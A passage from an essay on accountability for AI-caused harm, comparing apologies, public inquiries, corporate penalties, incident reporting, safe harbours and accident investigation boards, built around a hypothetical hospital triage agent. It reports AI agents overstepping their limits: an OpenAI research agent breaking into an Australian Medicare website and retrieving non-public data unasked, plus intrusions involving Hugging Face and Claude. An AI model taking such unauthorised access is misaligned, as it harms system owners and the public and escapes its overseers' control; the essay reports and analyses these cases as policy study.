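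Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied whether the law punishes the AI system, punishes a human in its place or punishes nobody. They reviewed the research in 2025 and found very little on what would satisfy people. Deleting a program might not feel like punishment, especially if the company kept a copy.

The experiments also concern robots, vehicles and hiring software, not agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may judge a machine more harshly if it seems aware of what it is doing. An agent that discusses its own conduct in fluent English might therefore attract more blame than the machines in these studies, even if it is no more aware than they are.

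Researchers could test this with the triage case. They could tell all participants that the agent ranked a patient too low, and tell half of them that an independent investigator had also questioned everyone involved, examined the records and found no carelessness. If the desire to punish someone were equally strong in both groups, Danaher's gap would be hard to close. If the second group mostly wanted the agent corrected and the patient looked after, a good investigation might close much of it.

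## Can an institution condemn a harm that has no culprit?

Suppose an investigator persuades the triage patient that nobody was careless, and the patient no longer wants anyone punished. The patient may still want someone in authority to say publicly that the injury mattered. The hospital can truthfully say so, but it can't truthfully say that anyone wronged the patient. Condemning a harm means saying that someone wronged the victim, so it requires a wrongdoer, though that may be a company.

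People mark serious harms with apologies, public inquiries, penalties on companies and, in the past, rituals that required no finding of fault. Each of these can acknowledge a harm, condemn someone for it, or leave the audience unsure which it has done.

### Can someone volunteer to answer for the harm?

Champagne and Tonkens would let a senior officer accept blame in advance for a military robot's actions. One philosopher objects that accepting blame in advance is useless if the officer turns out to be at fault, since others can blame the officer anyway. If the officer is not at fault, the philosopher argues, the blame is unfair, because saying you deserve blame does not make you deserve it.

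The same philosopher thinks that people can make themselves answerable instead, even after the harm. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation to those entitled to ask for one, and usually has other duties, such as apologising, checking on the injured person, and working to prevent a recurrence. The hospital's director could take on these duties simply by telling the patient, "I will answer for this."

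The argument is that this is like making a promise. If a friend promises to help you move house, you gain some control over what the friend must do, because you can insist on the help or let the friend off. The philosopher David Owens thinks promises bind people because this kind of control is valuable. Injured people have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an explanation, not just to give one, and they want to decide when that obligation has been met. A person who volunteers also gains a chance to help and to repair a relationship.

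Only people involved in developing or using the system can volunteer in this way, since an offer from a stranger would be irrelevant or even insulting. An offer is worth more if the person was close to the harm or contributed a lot to it. In the triage case, the clinician was closest, but the developer's chief engineer could explain more.

An obvious weakness is that nobody may volunteer. The philosopher replies that volunteering can be a moral duty when the harm is severe and nobody else can do it, and that employers could require it in certain jobs. For example, a hospital could put it in the director's contract. This would be much fairer than making the director accept blame, because explaining an accident is a lighter burden than being punished for it.

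Another objection is that the patient's need already obliges the hospital to explain, so volunteering to explain adds nothing. One reply is that wanting someone to owe you something does not make them owe it. Your neighbour may wish you were obliged to paint his house, but that doesn't oblige you to. This reply is less convincing for hospitals, which have a duty to look after their patients. English law already requires them to tell patients about serious safety incidents and apologise, whether or not anyone was at fault. For hospitals, then, the director's offer mainly adds a named person to ask. A similar offer from someone at the developer would add more, since the developer may never have dealt with the patient.

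Apologising is harder. Anyone can sincerely say "I'm sorry this happened to you", which expresses regret, but saying "I'm sorry for what I did to you" normally admits a wrong. A blameless director can therefore apologise only by expressing regret, and should make that clear, because a patient who takes the apology as a confession may later feel tricked.

Lawyers often advise against either kind of apology, and some legislatures have tried to remove the legal risk. In New South Wales, for example, an apology does not count as an admission of liability in most civil claims, even if the speaker admits fault. This makes apologies easier to give, but because the speaker risks less, the patient has more reason to look at what comes with the apology, such as access to the agent's records.

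### What did Australia condemn OpenAI for?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare website and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

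OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He expressed "extreme concern" about the incident, but he rebuked the company for what it did afterwards. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. His deputy, Richard Marles, compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence and stressed that nobody had asked it to.

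The delay is easy to condemn, because we can criticise a company for keeping quiet without settling whether software can be responsible for anything. People at OpenAI knew about the breach for about four weeks before they told the Australians. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later explained that they had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon accepted that this was the wrong decision.

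It is less clear whether anyone deserves blame for the access. Nobody intended it, but someone may still have been careless. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards on its public products. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called the company's cybersecurity "woeful" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). He wanted Australia to prosecute, and said OpenAI could have prevented such hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet. An agent researching medical spending needs some way to find information, but OpenAI could have given it a saved copy of the relevant websites. An investigator should determine whether it was reasonable to expect that in June 2026.

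Politicians' language left this question open. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable". A government can call an event unacceptable without accusing anyone of causing it carelessly, but many listeners will hear an accusation.

### Was OpenAI's apology a good one?

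OpenAI apologised on 29 September, Australian time, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company wrote that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that "we" should have handled the response better, then added, "We are sorry." A week later, Kwon read a similar apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said of the access, "That should not have happened," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

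The apology admits fault for the response and expresses regret about the access. That distinction would be right if OpenAI had taken proper care with the agent. But the wording also suits the company, because it makes the models the subject of the sentence about the break-in and moves quickly to the delay. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI's only mistake was sending an email late.

The hearing was better than the blog post because members of parliament could ask questions. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. He also promised faster warnings and a review of the company's tests back to November 2025, and supported a legal duty to report such breaches. Jo Briskey, who chaired the committee, told him the incident was "utterly unacceptable". Kwon was answerable in much the sense the philosopher describes, because he had to give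 an explanation and his listeners could say it was not good enough.

OpenAI still controlled much of the occasion. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Altman declined to appear, and that Kwon gave waiting journalists a statement but took no questions. Near the end, one committee member gave Kwon 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI. Pearlman thinks the apology was also an attempt to win back the public, whose goodwill AI companies need to build data centres and laboratories in the country. An apology can be both sincere and good for business. Listeners can judge it better if they choose who must answer their questions, which the committee could not do with Altman.

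The government also had a stake in who was blamed. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. These delays were much shorter than OpenAI's, but they gave ministers a reason to keep attention on the company. Still, Albanese asked officials to examine why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion.

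On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from this review and accepted them all. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the government planned new rules, including a safety regulator and independent checks of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government did not release the review's findings. Australians therefore got no official account of whether OpenAI had been careless in letting the agent reach the portal.

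The review also sought options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to stop this. A similar offence for AI agents would condemn a company for the precautions it failed to take. But the bribery offence depends on a person committing bribery, and an AI agent can't commit a crime, so legislators would have to define the forbidden event without referring to the agent's intent.

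### What can a public inquiry say?

Britain's Post Office scandal began when people refused to believe that an accounting system was making mistakes. From 1999 the Post Office installed the system, Fujitsu's Horizon, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. English law allowed judges to presume a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters rarely had access to such evidence.

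Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the public inquiry, which by law could not decide whether anyone was civilly or criminally liable. It could still establish facts from which readers would draw conclusions. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but the organisation kept insisting that the system's data were accurate.

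Unlike the triage case, this scandal had culprits, but public vindication did not have to wait until they were named. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained serious bugs. In 2024 Parliament cancelled hundreds of convictions at once. By the summer of 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,000 people. That year, police said they did not expect any criminal trial before 2028. People who had lived for two decades as convicted thieves were officially told that they had done nothing wrong, although nobody had yet gone to prison for what was done to them.

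In 2022 the inquiry also held hearings where subpostmasters described what the accusations had done to their health, marriages and standing in their villages. Williams later recommended that the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu set out plans for restorative justice, in which people who caused a harm meet those who suffered it. An institution that holds such hearings in public shows that it takes the harm seriously before it has decided who is responsible.

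Inquiries are slow, though, and need political support. Alan Bates and other subpostmasters had campaigned for years, but the government announced the law cancelling the convictions only after a television drama about the subpostmasters reached millions of viewers in January 2024. No government would hold an inquiry on this scale into a single hospital injury.

Smaller bodies can do something similar. An English coroner investigates how a person died without deciding whether anyone is liable, and can send a public warning to organisations that could prevent further deaths. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body examines failures of care without assigning blame, and could examine a pattern of bad rankings by triage agents. It investigates only a few subjects a year, so most injured patients would have to rely on someone closer to the hospital.

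### Does punishing a company condemn the right people?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration by concealing how MCAS worked. At the same time, the department agreed to defer the prosecution and to drop the charge if Boeing kept to the terms of the agreement.

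Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for a fund for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty was less than a tenth of the total. The agreement stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, and it attributed the deception to two technical pilots.

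The only person to face a criminal trial was Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. The acquittal does not prove that he behaved well, but it meant that no court had found any individual guilty, and the families were left with a description of Boeing's wrongdoing that the company itself had negotiated.

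The families objected that prosecutors had made the deal without consulting them. Judge Reed O'Connor agreed in October 2022 that they were victims of the alleged crime, with a right to be heard. In 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing offered to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department made a new agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the families. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He thought the agreement failed to serve the public interest but believed he lacked the power to block it. The families asked an appeals court to reinstate the case.

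A public trial might have ended in another acquittal, but a judge and jury could have decided what to say about Boeing, with the families present. Under the deferred prosecution, the families received money and Boeing had a large say in the wording.

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, and Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

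Unlike the criminal case over Elaine Herzberg's death, the verdict condemned the company without excusing the driver. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so they would be unavailable to the triage patient.

In 2017 New Zealand's highest court, the Supreme Court, ruled that the government's regulator had made an unlawful bargain by agreeing not to prosecute in return for money. The case followed an explosion at the Pike River coal mine that killed 29 men in November 2010. In 2013 the regulator dropped 12 safety charges against the mine's former chief executive, Peter Whittall, and the families received NZ$3.41 million from insurance. Anna Osborne, whose husband died in the mine, and Sonya Rockhouse, whose son did, challenged the arrangement. By the time the court ruled in 2017, it was too late to revive the charges.

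Prosecutors may drop a weak case, and a defendant may compensate victims voluntarily, but the court rejected exchanging one for the other. The families had lost husbands and sons, but the charges belonged to the public, and the regulator had no right to drop them in return for payment. A no-fault fund avoids this problem if it pays victims regardless of what prosecutors later decide. The same principle should apply when a company settles with the victim of an AI accident. The company can pay to settle the claim for damages, but it should not be able to end the investigation that way.

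### A ritual that needed no culprit

English law once had a way of marking a death without finding anyone at fault. From the Middle Ages until 1846, the Crown could claim an animal or object that had killed someone. The law called it a deodand, from the Latin for a thing to be given to God. If a cart crushed a man, even a careful owner had to hand it over or, as usually happened, pay the value a coroner's jury put on it. In theory the Crown spent the money on good works.

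The jurors were local people who might have known the dead man, and through their verdict they told the neighbourhood that his death required some response. But they also considered fault, often setting the value at a few pence when they thought nobody had done wrong and at far more when they were angry. Deodands became expensive once railways arrived. In December 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, and nine passengers died. An inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000.

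Five years later, Lord Campbell led the effort in Parliament that abolished deodands. The penalty depended on the price of the object, so a death under a locomotive could cost its owner hundreds of times as much as a death under a cart. The bereaved family had no right to the money. Railway companies also had obvious reasons to want deodands abolished. In the same year, Parliament gave families a right to sue over a relative's death, though they generally had to prove that someone was at fault. Deodands had been the one penalty that did not depend on blame, so their abolition left no penalty for blameless deaths.

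The closest equivalent for AI would be to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered some companies to do this, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021, because they had misused people's data to build their software. Deleting a model after a faultless accident would be more like a deodand. If the hospital permanently switched off the triage agent, the patient might feel that someone had taken the injury seriously. But if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the nurses do, switching it off would harm other patients. A developer could also withdraw a version it was about to replace anyway and present this as a sacrifice.

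The hospital's board could adopt a ritual that destroys nothing. It could open one public meeting a year by describing, with the patients' consent, each serious injury its software had contributed to and what the hospital had changed since. This would not condemn anyone, but it would make it harder for the hospital to treat the injuries as merely an insurance expense, provided that patients could attend and correct the description.

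### What could anyone say to the triage patient?

| | Who speaks | Who listens | Does it need fault? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking answerability | Someone involved in the harm | The victim | No | The company picks a harmless spokesperson |
| Apology | The person or company involved | The victim and the public | Only if it admits a wrong | Regret passes for a confession, or hides the need for one |
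| Public inquiry | An independent investigator | Victims, officials and the public | No, but it can find fault | Delay, or findings that stay secret |
| Punishing a company | A court or jury | The company, its industry and victims | Yes, if it is to condemn | A negotiated statement, or one employee on trial |
| Ritual | A jury or public body | The community | No | An arbitrary cost or an empty gesture |

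In the triage case, the independent investigator should speak first, explaining what happened and reporting no sign of carelessness. The director can then apologise for what happened without admitting fault, and promise to answer the patient's questions. The developer should send an engineer who can explain the ranking, even if a communications manager would be more comfortable in front of an audience.

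If strict liability requires the developer to pay, the court should describe the payment as compensation. Officials should not present a civil penalty that requires no proof of fault as evidence of wrongdoing. Otherwise the public will take the word "guilty" less seriously, and the next company that ignores a warning will find it easier to claim that it was merely unlucky.

The investigator may also be wrong. If an engineer's ignored warning turns up two years later, the director's apology will no longer be adequate and the patient will be entitled to a different one. The settlement should therefore leave the patient free to speak in public, and the investigator free to reopen the case.

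## Can one regime serve all four functions at once?

Suppose an engineer at the triage agent's developer saw an odd test result before the release and reasonably judged it harmless. An investigator wants the engineer to talk about it freely. The patient's lawyer wants to use it in court, and a regulator may want to penalise the company for it. The engineer will be willing to say more or less depending on which of them will hear it.

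Hoefer points out that a candid report on an AI incident may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Keeping the report secret encourages candour but leaves the patient without the facts. A safe harbour also encourages candour, but gives up a penalty that might have made the company more careful. A fund that pays patients only if they agree not to sue saves them a lawsuit, but they lose the public hearing and discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

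### What would make a company report?

Some of these conflicts are avoidable. Suppose the developer is strictly liable for the patient's $10 million loss, but the patient has only a 30% chance of finding enough evidence to win. Staying silent costs the developer $3 million on average. If a report would raise the patient's chance to 90%, reporting costs an average of $9 million, and a $1 million fine for staying silent would still leave silence less expensive.

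| Rule | Cost of silence, before any fine | Cost of reporting | Patient's chance of winning after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can use the report | $3 million | $9 million | 90% |
| Courts cannot use the report | $3 million | $3 million | 30% |
| Reporting brings immunity for the accident | $3 million | $0 | 0% |
| Courts cannot use the report, but the patient gets the logs anyway | $9 million | $9 million | 90% |

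Immunity gives the developer the strongest reason to report, but it hurts the patient's chance of winning. The last rule is better because the patient can still win and the developer gains nothing by staying silent, so even a small fine is enough to make it report. The rule works only if the patient gets the logs whether or not the developer reports, so the hospital should keep its own copy.

### How aviation separates investigation from payment

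After an airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine or prosecute anyone. It also offers information and help to survivors and families, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The airline and the manufacturer can assign engineers to the investigation, but not lawyers or insurers.

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Courts have not read this as covering every fact the board collects, but CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* explains that judges may admit at most the factual portions, not the board's opinion on the probable cause. Experts cannot get around the rule by repeating the board's conclusions. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion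 That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge threw out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement based on it. The families' experts must reach their own conclusions from the wreckage, the maintenance records and other evidence.

Under a separate rule, a judge can let the parties to a lawsuit hear a cockpit voice recording only after reviewing it privately and deciding that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial. A similar rule could cover an engineer's interview with an AI incident investigator.

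In the European Union, Regulation 996/2010 requires an independent authority to investigate serious accidents without apportioning blame. Nobody may use witnesses' statements to the authority for other purposes unless a court or other competent body decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to this and future investigations. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what they are doing about it or why they will do nothing.

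Regulation 376/2014 protects people who report problems before an accident. Unless criminal law applies, governments may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report. Employers may not punish staff over a report either. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. The American penalty waiver has similar exceptions, but the European rule also restricts employers.

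Passengers do not have to wait for any of these investigations to end to be compensated. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, the airline must pay for deaths and injuries in an accident even if it was not careless, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000) per passenger. It also owes any loss above that limit unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. The airline can then try to recover the money from others, such as the manufacturer. European airlines must make an advance payment within 15 days of identifying who is entitled to it.

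The NTSB's weak point is that it cannot make anyone follow its advice. Its investigation of the 2025 collision over Washington produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). When a House bill did not fully implement the recommendations, the NTSB could only object, though House leaders then accepted its technical help and revised the bill. The board had already urged regulators to require equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, but the Federal Aviation Administration had not done so.

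Railway accident reports are a closer comparison for reports that AI companies write about themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, nobody may use a railway's own report in a damages suit over the accident it describes. The provision does not stop a regulator from acting on the report. Representative Moran's AI bill would prevent that, so it would give up more deterrence than the railway rule to get the same kind of report.

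### Three bodies in New Zealand medicine

New Zealand also separates these jobs. The accident compensation scheme pays injured patients. The Health and Disability Commissioner decides whether a provider breached a patient's rights and can recommend an apology or a change in practice. The commissioner can refer serious cases to an independent prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges before the Health Practitioners Disciplinary Tribunal. The tribunal can fine practitioners, suspend them or cancel their registration.

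The separation used to be less complete. Until 2005 the scheme had to find a "medical error" before it could pay some claims, so a doctor who helped a patient claim might be helping to build a case against a colleague. Parliament removed that requirement. Although the scheme now pays without finding fault, it must still warn the responsible authorities if its claims suggest a risk to the public.

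However, a patient who wants money, an answer and a hearing may have to approach several offices, and few of the harmed patients in the earlier New Zealand study approached any. The system also covers people better than software. The tribunal disciplines registered practitioners and the commissioner deals with those who provide health services, so an overseas developer of a triage agent would probably be outside the authority of both.

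### Disclosure, apology and payment in one programme

Some American hospitals combine functions that New Zealand keeps separate. In a communication-and-resolution programme, the hospital tells the patient about the harm, investigates it, explains what it found and tries to prevent a recurrence. If poor care caused the harm, the hospital also apologises and offers compensation.

The University of Michigan's health system has done this since 2001. State law helps, according to ASHRM, a professional society for hospital risk managers. Patients must wait six months before suing, which gives the hospital time to investigate, and their lawyers cannot obtain the hospital committee's review of the case through discovery. The hospital still tells the patient the outcome.

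*Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (2010) compares the periods before and after full implementation, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median claim took about 11 months to resolve, down from 16. Total liability costs fell by 59%. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study period.

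A later evaluation compared four hospitals that had adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that had not. PSNet's *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* summarises the effect as positive or neutral on every measure, including new claims and total costs. Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, a news article on the same evaluation, reports that new claims fell at the community hospitals and at one of the two academic medical centres, but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals. These results are less dramatic than Michigan's, but they are better evidence that hospitals can afford to be honest.

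Evidence that patients become safer is much weaker. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviews 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them about these programmes. Three of the four that measured claims found a decrease. None of the 17 examined patient deaths or illness. Fewer claims could mean that care improved, that patients felt fairly treated, or that some patients accepted too little compensation.

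The last possibility matters because the hospital judges its own care. AHRQ, the US health-care quality agency, describes a New York trial with 125 cases, of which 20 led to a claim or lawsuit. In 11 of those 20, substandard care had caused the harm, but the hospital had offered compensation in only three. People who receive no offer are more likely to sue, so the hospital probably made offers in a larger share of such cases across all 125. Even so, eight patients had to make a claim or go to court over harm for which the programme was supposed to compensate them.

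Under this model, the hospital in the triage case would owe the patient an honest explanation but no money. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* limits compensation to harm from inappropriate care, and Michigan defends its care in court if it considers it reasonable. The patient would still need an insurer or fund that pays regardless of fault.

Michigan also had the advantage of a closed medical staff and its own insurance company, and it often accepted legal responsibility itself. In the triage case, however, the hospital and the developer have different insurers, and each may wait for the other to apologise first.

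### How much should a safe harbour for AI protect?

GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the safe harbour covers. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which could mean only that nobody can use the report against them, or that they escape liability for any accident they report.

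The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other safety rules. A narrow safe harbour is compatible with this and could keep reports and engineers' interviews out of damages suits while leaving logs, test results and internal warnings open to discovery. It should not cover recklessness, and a company that files a misleading report, as Cruise did, should lose its protection.

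A pilot could start with near misses, because nobody has been injured and no victim would lose anything. Regulators would give up some penalties and could check whether reports became more frequent or more detailed. The comparison would be rough, since only a few companies build the most powerful models, and a rise in reports could also mean that their agents were behaving worse.

IAPS also suggests a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. A developer would pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually, as long as it took part in good faith. This rewards honesty without affecting anyone's right to compensation.

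Companies have proposed their own exchange. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, whose members would report break-ins by their AI systems and some near misses, and preserve the evidence. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The draft sets deadlines of four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

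TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* notes that the draft has no legal safe harbour and no independent organisation to hold the data. NASA's aviation system has both, and without them a company's lawyers have good reason to keep detail out of its reports. The 30-day publication rule is worth copying anyway, because it would let a competitor learn about a failure while its own agents were still running.

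### Who would investigate AI accidents?

Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the president would appoint five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and digital forensics experts. It would work separately from regulators and "without assigning legal fault or liability". In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a similar proposal with support from both parties.

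An AI board with subpoena power would avoid the main weakness of METR's investigation at OpenAI, which was that the company set the terms. The board would also need to run the models involved, since the best evidence about the Claude intrusions came from rerunning the models. The board should publish the facts, its recommendations and the company's replies, but hold back security weaknesses until someone has fixed them. Courts should be able to get whatever the company had before the board arrived. Otherwise, a company could give the board a damaging document and then refuse to give it to the patient.

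Telling a board not to assign fault does not by itself keep its report out of court, so aviation law separately bars the report in section 1154(b). But a complete bar may go too far for AI. After a plane crash, the families can usually hire experts who know the aircraft type. Few people outside a developer can analyse its model, so a board's technical findings may be the only independent ones available. Courts should be able to use them, though not the board's opinion on the cause.

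Markey's board would not help the triage patient. It would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, along with near misses and weaknesses in the supply chain. A wrong ranking in an emergency department is not a hack, even though hospitals are critical infrastructure.

Existing safety bodies may be better placed to handle such cases. Taylor (2026) reports in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has begun to investigate ambient voice technology, software that listens to conversations with patients and drafts the notes. The body can require people to give evidence, and the law keeps what they say confidential, with narrow exceptions. An investigator who already understands emergency departments could bring in AI specialists more easily than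 an AI board could learn how nurses manage a queue of patients.

### Why not leave it to the courts?

A critic could say that ordinary lawsuits already perform all four functions at once. A court can order a company to hand over documents, question its staff in public, award damages and declare that it did wrong. Lawsuits can also produce evidence that a voluntary postmortem would not. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find, and the jury heard it.

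The critic could add that splitting the functions lets companies choose the least demanding ones. A developer could file a report to get immunity, pay a small levy into a fund, invite friendly investigators and publish an apology, and never have to defend its decisions before a judge. The fear is reasonable, because companies do seek such protection. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes a Senate telecommunications bill, arguing that it would limit both major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. Some legislators want to expand liability instead. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

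But a lawsuit combines the functions only if someone sues, can prove a case and does not settle quietly. Most people who blame someone for an injury never sue. The triage patient could spend years on a negligence claim and lose, because nobody was negligent. The judge would also hear about only one patient, while preventing the next injury might depend on spotting a pattern in hundreds of near misses at other hospitals.

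But the critic is right that the company should not choose which process applies. Completing one process should not excuse it from another, and the duties to report, preserve evidence and pay should all begin with the incident. If the patient receives money from a fund and later wins damages, the court can subtract the earlier payment so that nobody pays twice. Going through several processes would cost companies more than going through one, and some of that cost would reach hospitals through higher prices.

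### The triage patient's case, from start to finish

In a combined design, the hospital would save the agent's log on the first day, give the patient a copy, and explain that software had set the order of the queue. The hospital's insurer would pay the patient without asking who was at fault, starting with an advance for urgent care. The developer would report the failure to the health regulator, which would warn other hospitals.

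The health investigator would then question the clinician and the engineers in confidence, rerun the case and publish the findings. The developer would have 90 days to respond to the recommendations. Meanwhile, the insurer would claim its money back from the developer under strict liability. The patient could still sue for any remaining loss, and the time limit for suing would start only when the investigator published.

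| Function | Who serves it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The developer, by repaying the insurer, and regulators, by requiring tests | An incentive to prevent failures nobody detects or losses too large to pay |
| Redress | The hospital's insurer | Payment for patients who cannot show that the delay probably caused their injury |
| Institutional learning | The health investigator and the regulator | Power to make every developer fix the same fault |
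| Moral expression | The investigator, who explains, and the hospital's director, who answers questions | Condemnation, because nobody did wrong |

Some of these gaps have remedies. A fund could pay patients in proportion to the chance that the delay caused their injury, and the regulator could make the investigator's test cases compulsory for every triage agent. The gap in condemnation has no such remedy unless the investigator turns out to be wrong about the facts.

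This design would be hardest to apply if the engineer admitted in a confidential interview to having understood the danger and released the agent anyway. The investigator should then tell the regulator that the case needs a separate inquiry, without passing on the interview. The regulator would have the logs and test results but would have to question the engineer again, and this time the engineer might refuse to answer.
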